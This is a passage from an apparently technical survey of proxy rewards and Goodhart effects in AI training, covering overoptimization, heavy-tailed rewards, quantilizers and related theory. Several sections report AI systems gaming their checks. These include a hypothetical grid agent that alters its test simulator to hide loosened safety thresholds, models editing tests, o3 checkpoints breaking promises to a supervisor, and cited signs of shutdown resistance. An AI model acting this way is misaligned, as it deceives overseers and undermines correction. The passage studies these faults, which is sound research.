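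A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T set between two baselines. The higher baseline, called the contemporary value, is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, so the world stays about as good as it was. The lower baseline, the primordial value, comes from an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something useless to us. A catastrophe in this sense is therefore considerably worse than what an incompetent machine would produce.

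The main theorem says that if the agent's expected result is at least T, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about true utility:

(1/a) · [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

B is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It grows as good outcomes become rarer. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the worlds the agent might face, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

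The division by *a* reflects the need to identify more than one safe outcome, because the agent may be unable to reach any particular one. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer has to identify about a million of them.

The theorem makes several assumptions.

- The agent knows how the world responds to its actions and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
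- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without using any information about the actual environment beyond what true utility contains.
- True utility depends only on outcomes and lies between −1 and 1, and the primordial value is at least 0.
- The values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about has nothing to do with how good they are.

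For example, if T is 0.5 and B is 0.01, the bracket equals about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is far more than anyone could write by hand, but small for a dataset.

For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits can identify a safe one. The bracket reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. The theorem proves that the requirement can be prohibitive, but nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are, so we don't know whether it is prohibitive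 in practice.

The least realistic assumption is that values are independent. People who dislike one kind of blackout will dislike similar ones too. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes within a group are equally good, and the values of different groups are still independent. The same formula then applies, with a as the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. That is reasonable for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" might be attainable almost every time, and the factor 1/a would then be close to 1. The size of the requirement therefore depends on whether people's values sort outcomes into a few broad groups or an enormous number of narrow ones.

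### Why limited capability can help

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that chooses a mixture of policies P to maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimization pressure. The KL term penalizes the agent for moving away from P₀. The solution multiplies each policy's probability under P₀ by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), the same formula Cross and colleagues use as an example of an optimizer.

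The theorem shows that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some amount of pressure give a better result than the uninformed baseline, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true utility. The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of true utility plus random noise. At low pressure the noise averages out, while the true utility component consistently favors the better policies.

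The table of 1,000 states shows the same pattern, with true utility rising from 0.45 to 0.78 before it collapses. But not every proxy allows such a gain. On the four-setting railway, starting with all settings equally likely, even a little pressure lowers true utility, from 0.50 to 0.49 at k = 1. Goldilocks' Law is also an existence result, so a designer can't use it to work out how much pressure is right or how large the gain will be.

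### Heavy-tailed errors

AI developers already use a penalty of this form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Developers hope the reward model stays accurate as long as the language model doesn't stray far.

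*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed. In its model, the proxy reward U is the true utility V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme values are more likely than under an exponential distribution.

KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely a policy makes each answer than it originally was, averaged over the answers the policy gives. A policy can exploit this averaging by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally giving an answer whose reward is far too high. Suppose it raises the probability of a reward above t to 10/t. Those answers then contribute at least 10 to its expected reward, whatever t is. The table shows the resulting KL divergence if rewards above t originally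 had a probability of 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light one).

| Reward threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL penalty, heavy tail | KL penalty, light tail | Rényi penalty, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same benefit for almost no penalty by choosing rarer, more extreme answers, whereas with the light tail the penalty levels off near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

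If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't improve it much, so true utility stays about the same while the proxy reward rises very high. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The outcome is milder than the catastrophes in the other two papers because, although the training achieves nothing useful, it need not leave people much worse off than the reference policy did.

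When the error and true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes utility grow without bound. This can fail if the error and utility are not independent. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is correct on average at every level of true utility, but whose errors occur only among mediocre answers. An agent that selects for higher and higher scores ends up with mediocre answers, because very high scores result more often from large errors than from real quality.

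They also tested two open reward models. One model's rewards for 16,000 chatbot answers looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, because using the best example 1% of the time would incur a KL penalty of about 13 and raise the expected reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently.

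Even with a heavy tail, the failure isn't certain. Kwa and colleagues think that if the penalty has a fixed weight, training will more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, and utility may rise too. They consider failure likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, a policy gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

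One remedy is to limit the reward, but a trading program with limited rewards could then have no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one. Another is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare answer common much more heavily. The last column of the table uses one version of it, ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x), where Q is the reference policy and P the new one. This penalty rises as the answers become more extreme. For a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in the table, Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but this doesn't guarantee that true utility improves.

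### Objections to the assumptions

Cross and colleagues' catastrophes and the main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* require an agent that maximizes its proxy fully or comes arbitrarily close. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that it may not be obvious that AI agents optimize goals in this way. Developers also usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system isn't explicitly maximizing an outcome-based objective when people use it, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were. Still, harm may begin long before full maximization. In the 1,000-state world, most of the value is gone by k = 50. But k has no agreed scale for real systems, so we can't use the theorems to estimate how close any of them is to the point where utility starts to fall.

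Another objection is that designers can correct an objective after they see what it does. Marklund and colleagues agree that a fixed objective is a poor choice, and suggest agents that keep learning what people want from feedback, questions and observation. They also agree that a designer can usually patch any failure once someone has identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They imagine a coding agent for an electricity grid that is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer could forbid both changes, but only after thinking of them or seeing them happen, and altering the simulator hides the evidence that the thresholds were loosened. Cross and colleagues add that a maximizer might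 work around attempts to correct it. Correction therefore works well for mistakes that are visible and reversible, but less well for others.

The last objection concerns the range of proxies and values that the models allow. Cross and colleagues look for the worst proxy that could pass a test, while Marklund and colleagues assume that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. In a related argument, Turner and colleagues count the ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes and find that most of them favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that such counts are weak evidence about an agent that has learned its values. For example, the many crimes a person could commit do not make it likely that they would rather rob an old lady than help her across the street. Thorstad also argues that language models understand human morality well enough to be less prone to exploit a badly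 worded goal. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A good answer to a hypothetical question shows that a model can recognize what people want, but not what it would do after further training on a flawed reward. The objection still weakens any claim that catastrophe is likely because bad objectives outnumber good ones. It is less effective against the theorem about information, which allows a designer to supply as much information as necessary. Language models learn from far more than 290 megabytes of text, some of which describes what people value, so training might already meet a requirement of that size. But the theorem gives only a minimum, and an objective that contains enough information can still be wrong about the outcomes a strong optimizer would reach.

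## What trained AI systems do when their reward is pushed hard

Researchers study how ordinary proxies behave by training an AI system on one reward and tracking a truer measure of the intended goal without training on it. In many of these experiments, the truer measure rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps improving.

Three faults can produce that pattern. The designer may have left something out of the reward, as in Russell's claim. A learned reward model may cover everything that matters but score some answers wrongly. Or training may have taught the system to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, and it could keep doing so after the reward is corrected.

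### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured an effect that others had often noticed. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels.

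Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

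The proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

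Gao and colleagues tested language models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger, more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. Both models reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answer with the highest proxy score at three values of n.

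| Answers sampled | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores on single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves. But the gold model rated "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. The gold score is only a stand-in for human judgment, and the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the two.

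### Newer models and more data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, but the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M.

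In their explanation, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random answers is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) better than average. For an answer that nobody compared, the best estimate from the data is average quality.

In this model, too little data alone does not make true quality fall. The ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so the answers it selects are on average as good as their scores. Optimizing harder eventually stops raising true quality but does not lower it. The falling curves therefore require a proxy that scores the selected answers too high, as real reward models often do.

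Many developers now use rubrics for tasks without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "uses clear language", and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics for 600 steps, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The table gives the stronger judge's scores and the training reward as percentages.

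| Model and subject | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 96.9 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 97.2 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 96.2 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 92.7 |

The stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score rose. By the end, GPT-4o mini gave the model's answers 72%, 44 points more than the stronger judge did. A fixed bias in either judge could explain a constant gap, but not scores that move in opposite directions. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, so the gap's growth is more informative than its size.

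Sometimes training on a proxy reward doesn't help even early on. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong.

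Other training methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results when GPT-4's judgments were used as the truer measure. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores was overoptimized within 200 steps. Updating the proxy restored its agreement with the expert, but the next round of training overoptimized it just as fast.

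### Proxies that fail outside ordinary behavior

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why a designer might choose a proxy that later fails. A designer usually has some ordinary behavior in mind, such as the way people drive, and under that behavior the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. Laidlaw and colleagues call this behavior the base policy, and they count something as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward under that policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than under the base policy.

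The definition was tested in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. The rows use different scales.

| Task | Proxy | Base policy | Proxy optimized freely | Proxy optimized with the best penalty | True reward optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic (thousands) | Average speed of all cars | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
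| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | Reward model with 70 million parameters | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without constraints led to worse results than the base policy. In the traffic task, commuting cost rose 25-fold.

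These results can't show how often proxies fail, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked tasks in which other researchers had already seen reward hacking and tuned the training to reproduce it. The chatbot's "true" reward was also a learned model, and they did not optimize it directly because they found that a chatbot trained hard enough on it could exploit it too. Marklund and colleagues warn of catastrophe from more capable systems, but write that most published examples of reward hacking are benign.

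### Why a modest push often helps

The penalty in the table discourages the system from moving far from the base policy. With the best penalty, optimizing the same proxies that had failed improved on the base policy in all five tasks. The improvement was about 85% of that from optimizing the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 21% in the pandemic task. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to identify the best penalty, and a designer would not have it.

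A short calculation explains why the early part of training tends to help. Suppose that training makes each outcome more or less likely in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below average. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* uses this approximation to predict whether a proxy will be useful. A small push of size η then changes the average true reward by

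η · Cov(proxy reward, true reward)

The covariance between the training reward and the true reward is positive when the two tend to rise together. It depends on the outcomes the system currently produces, so it changes during training. With further training, the true reward rises while the covariance is positive, stops rising when the covariance reaches zero, and falls if the covariance becomes negative.

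This rule is exact for the exponential optimizer that Cross and colleagues used. In their railway example, where even slight pressure did harm, the covariance starts at −0.01. In the 1,000-state world, it starts positive and turns negative once the wrongly rated state becomes likely enough.

A proxy that passes Laidlaw and colleagues' test has a positive covariance with the true reward at the start, so under this approximation the first small push increases the true reward. Real training can't always adjust outcomes as freely as the approximation assumes. In the traffic task, for example, one action affects everything that happens afterward.

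Some imperfect proxies never cause a decline in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which gets every score wrong but still ranks every answer correctly. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for random errors. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and both follow bell curves, answers with higher proxy scores are always better on average. When the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds an average of half a point of true quality.

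The harm a proxy reward causes depends on which answers it gets wrong, as well as how many. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among the best answers largely determines the result, because optimization moves a model toward answers with high scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by how they affect training, including some that help it.

### What happened to quantities outside the reward

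The traffic task is the clearest test of Russell's claim. A self-driving car stopped on the on-ramp and never moved again, trapping the cars behind it. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose. The trapped cars' waiting time grew for as long as the simulation ran.

The proxy, average speed, included the trapped cars, but a stopped car can lower the average only by a limited amount, while its commute can grow indefinitely. Waiting time was outside the reward and competed with highway speed, and it went to an extreme, as the theory predicts for such a variable.

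In the insulin task, the proxy reward prioritized saving money on insulin. Typical blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range, and measured health risk rose to about eight times its level under the base policy.

Yang and colleagues found a milder version in language models. They did not reward variety, and late in training the models' answers collapsed into similar, template-like text. Variety lowers the reward whenever one template scores even slightly higher than the alternatives, because each answer that departs from that template earns slightly less.

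Answer length is harder to interpret because it can affect a reward even when the designer never mentions it. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, a reward model may learn to score length itself highly. In *Better Call Reward*, the trained model's answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. A combined score for such surface features rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its ceiling. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

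The optimizer would then increase length because doing so raises the score. In the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, correcting for length changed the balance between optimization and quality but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

So the waiting time went to an extreme, variety fell substantially, and length rose by a limited amount. None of these experiments tracked a quantity unrelated to the reward, so they don't test the prediction that such a quantity would stay the same or drift.

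### Learning to please the grader

A system can also do well on a reward for the wrong reason. Suppose one model writes honest reports because its developers want honesty, and another does so because it expects its grader to reward honesty. As long as the grader does reward honesty, the two behave identically and get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They studied checkpoints (saved copies) from four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The procedure has three steps.

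1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. Train a copy of the model on them.
2. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behavior. The more it follows the grader's supposed preference, the more the model is seeking reward.

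The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't simply imitate one. Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that later checkpoints became more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to the documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some longer ones.

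Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards task completion therefore changed its behavior little, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it far more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar difference between the early and late checkpoints.

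Training on flawed rewards seems to strengthen models' tendency to shift toward a grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one choice of coding style, one of these models shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

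The main evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. Training on fictional documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it failed on three of four evaluations for the model trained to please users.

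Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differs between environments that are easy to exploit and those that are not, and that this difference grows during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell.

### Telling the three causes apart

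Each of the three faults needs a different fix. The pandemic proxy would omit political cost even if a perfect judge calculated the proxy from unlimited data, so the designer has to add the missing term.

More data and larger reward models help reduce errors in what a reward model learns. Gao and colleagues' experiment involved this kind of error. The gold model and the proxy scored the same text, so the designers had left nothing out of the labels, but the proxy learned them imperfectly. However, Gao and colleagues point out that a reward model that fails to learn a relevant feature behaves much like one whose designer omitted it.

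Yang and colleagues' results show at least one of these faults and possibly both. Their two judges applied the same criteria to the same answers, so the growing gap between the scores came from the judges, not from a missing criterion. The stronger judge's score could also have fallen because the training rubrics omitted qualities that the benchmark's rubrics included.

They describe the trained model as catering to its judge, but their experiment can't distinguish a general habit of doing so from a few learned tricks, such as opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the judge and see whether its behavior changes accordingly, as Højmark and colleagues did.

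If a model has the habit, correcting the reward may improve its behavior but leave the habit in place. The late o3 checkpoint kept most of its promises only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. When it believed the grader rewarded dishonesty, it broke most of them, even though the documents described OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty.

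## Which engineering remedies carry over to AI objectives

Engineers repaired incomplete objectives by adding flight conditions, removing shape variables, designing for a range of uncertainty and adding constraints. Each remedy has a counterpart in AI, though developers usually must apply it without a reliable measure of true utility.

### Varied training environments

An extra training environment is the counterpart of an extra flight condition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

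Moving the coin around should fix this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains such effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads by selection. Roughly, training makes a habit more common if the habit tends to occur together with high reward, even if the habit isn't part of how the reward is defined. In one simulation, the reward depended on the quality of an action, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes.

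Suppose an untrained agent runs left or right at random and earns 1 point for reaching the coin. The table shows how each of three habits covaries with the reward.

| Habit | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run right | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Go to the coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Do whatever the grader rewards | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training on both levels no longer favors running right, but it equally favors reaching the coin and doing whatever the grader rewards. To separate these two habits, a developer would need a level whose grader rewards something other than reaching the coin, and training on that level would favor doing whatever the grader rewards. Airfoil designers don't have this problem, because a wing with low drag at every speed it will fly is a good wing in that respect, whatever produced its shape.

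Variety may even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. If all 10,000 training attempts take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practiced in every attempt. Spreading the attempts across 100 environments leaves each such trick with about 100, while a general strategy can still be practiced in all 10,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

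*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the threshold for dominance is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary intermediate reasoning. But it notes that several related motives share these properties, so varied training might favor one of those instead.

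Experiments so far have had mixed results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The models improved on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B did better in fields outside its training and resisted prompts that urged it to adopt a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker in the other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

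These results show that good behavior can spread beyond the training environments. They don't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that seeks its grader's approval could also do well on such tests. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 can distinguish reward-seeking from good behavior, but their finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That test did not compare more and less varied training, so van der Weij and colleagues' prediction remains open.

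Varying the environments also can't supply a value that all of them omit. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes in which an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task, so it rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. A thousand such sandboxes would share the same omission, much as extra cruise conditions failed to protect an airliner's wing from buffet. Drela's rule that the number of conditions should grow with the degrees of freedom also doesn't give a practical target for a model with billions of parameters.

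### Several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Suppose three reward models score three possible answers out of 10.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 7 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Contains a phrase that model A overrates | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7.3 | 6 | 5 |
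| Confident, with invented citations | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 2 |

If only the first two answers are available, ranking them by model A's score or by the average score selects the worse one. Ranking them by their lowest score from any model, a form of worst-case design, selects the better one. Once the answer with invented citations is available, every method selects it, because all three models make the same mistake.

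In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues tested this remedy in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. They used either the lowest score from the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Both methods nearly eliminated overoptimization when a program chose the highest-scoring of many answers. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the rest.

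This is good evidence that an ensemble can filter out errors peculiar to one reward model, but not that it can correct for values missing from the labels, since every member learned from the same kind of labels. Neth argues more generally that every proxy in a set can miss a feature that nobody can measure. Airfoil designers get new information about drag when they add a flight condition at a new speed, but adding a fourth reward model trained on the same judgments provides much less new information.

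### Penalties, early stopping and quantilizers

Reducing the number of shape variables has no simple counterpart in AI. A smaller language model has fewer degrees of freedom, but Gao and colleagues found that the larger of their two models exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one.

Developers limit how far a model's behavior can move from a reference policy, much as Poole and colleagues built airfoils from variations found in a library of existing ones. A reference policy that learned from human writing also keeps the search near things people have already made, which makes the results somewhat less original. All five of Laidlaw and colleagues' faulty proxies became useful with a well-chosen penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

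The two remedies are only partly alike, because removing shape variables makes some shapes impossible, whereas a KL penalty only discourages behavior that is unusual on average. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, the policy keeps the penalty small by giving extreme answers very rarely.

Another option is to stop optimizing early, which would have kept the dips out of the drag curve of Li and colleagues' multipoint airfoil. In Neth's version for AI, the designer builds the best proxy available, lets the system optimize it until true utility starts to fall, then stops, improves the proxy and repeats. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its value.

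It can be hard to know when to stop optimizing. The harm may appear long after the optimization that caused it. An unrelated event, such as a natural disaster, may reduce true utility while the optimization is helping, and the designer would then stop for the wrong reason. True utility can also fall from the start, as in the railway example. The designer must also be able to switch the system off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

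A quantilizer is a four-step algorithm that limits each choice the system makes. Cross and colleagues credit the idea to Taylor (2016) and mention it as one way to limit optimization pressure instead of relying only on training.

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action without optimization. It might describe what people usually do.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy scores.
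3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base probability, and discard the others.
4. Choose at random among the remaining actions, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The 1,000-state world, in which the proxy gives its highest score to one worthless state, shows the effect.

| q | States the quantilizer chooses among | Chance of the wrongly rated state | Expected true utility |
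|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 50 | 2% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The exponential optimizer never gets above about 0.79 in this world. The quantilizer does better over a wide range of q, so the designer doesn't have to know the best q exactly.

A quantilizer also guarantees a limit on the risk of disaster, because discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/q. If ordinary behavior causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with a q of 1% causes it at most one time in 10,000, however high it scores on the proxy. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a policy could raise the chance of an extreme answer from one in a million to one in ten for a modest KL penalty.

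The guarantee depends on disasters being rare in the base distribution. On the four-setting railway, where a random choice causes a crash a quarter of the time, a quantilizer with a q of 50% picks at random between the setting that causes the crash and the best setting. Its expected utility is 0.45, lower than the 0.50 from choosing at random among all four.

Long tasks also weaken the guarantee. If an agent applies a q of 10% separately to each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 10 billion times as likely as before. Applying q once to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to commit to a plan in advance. The guarantee also offers little protection on ambitious tasks. If people succeed at something once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer based on human behavior needs a q of about one in a billion to succeed reliably, which allows the risk of disaster to grow by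 a factor of up to a billion.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Robust design accounts for uncertain speeds, loads and shapes. For an AI system, the objective itself can be uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the true reward.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind. The probability that a designer with a given true reward would write a particular stated reward is

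P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β·V)

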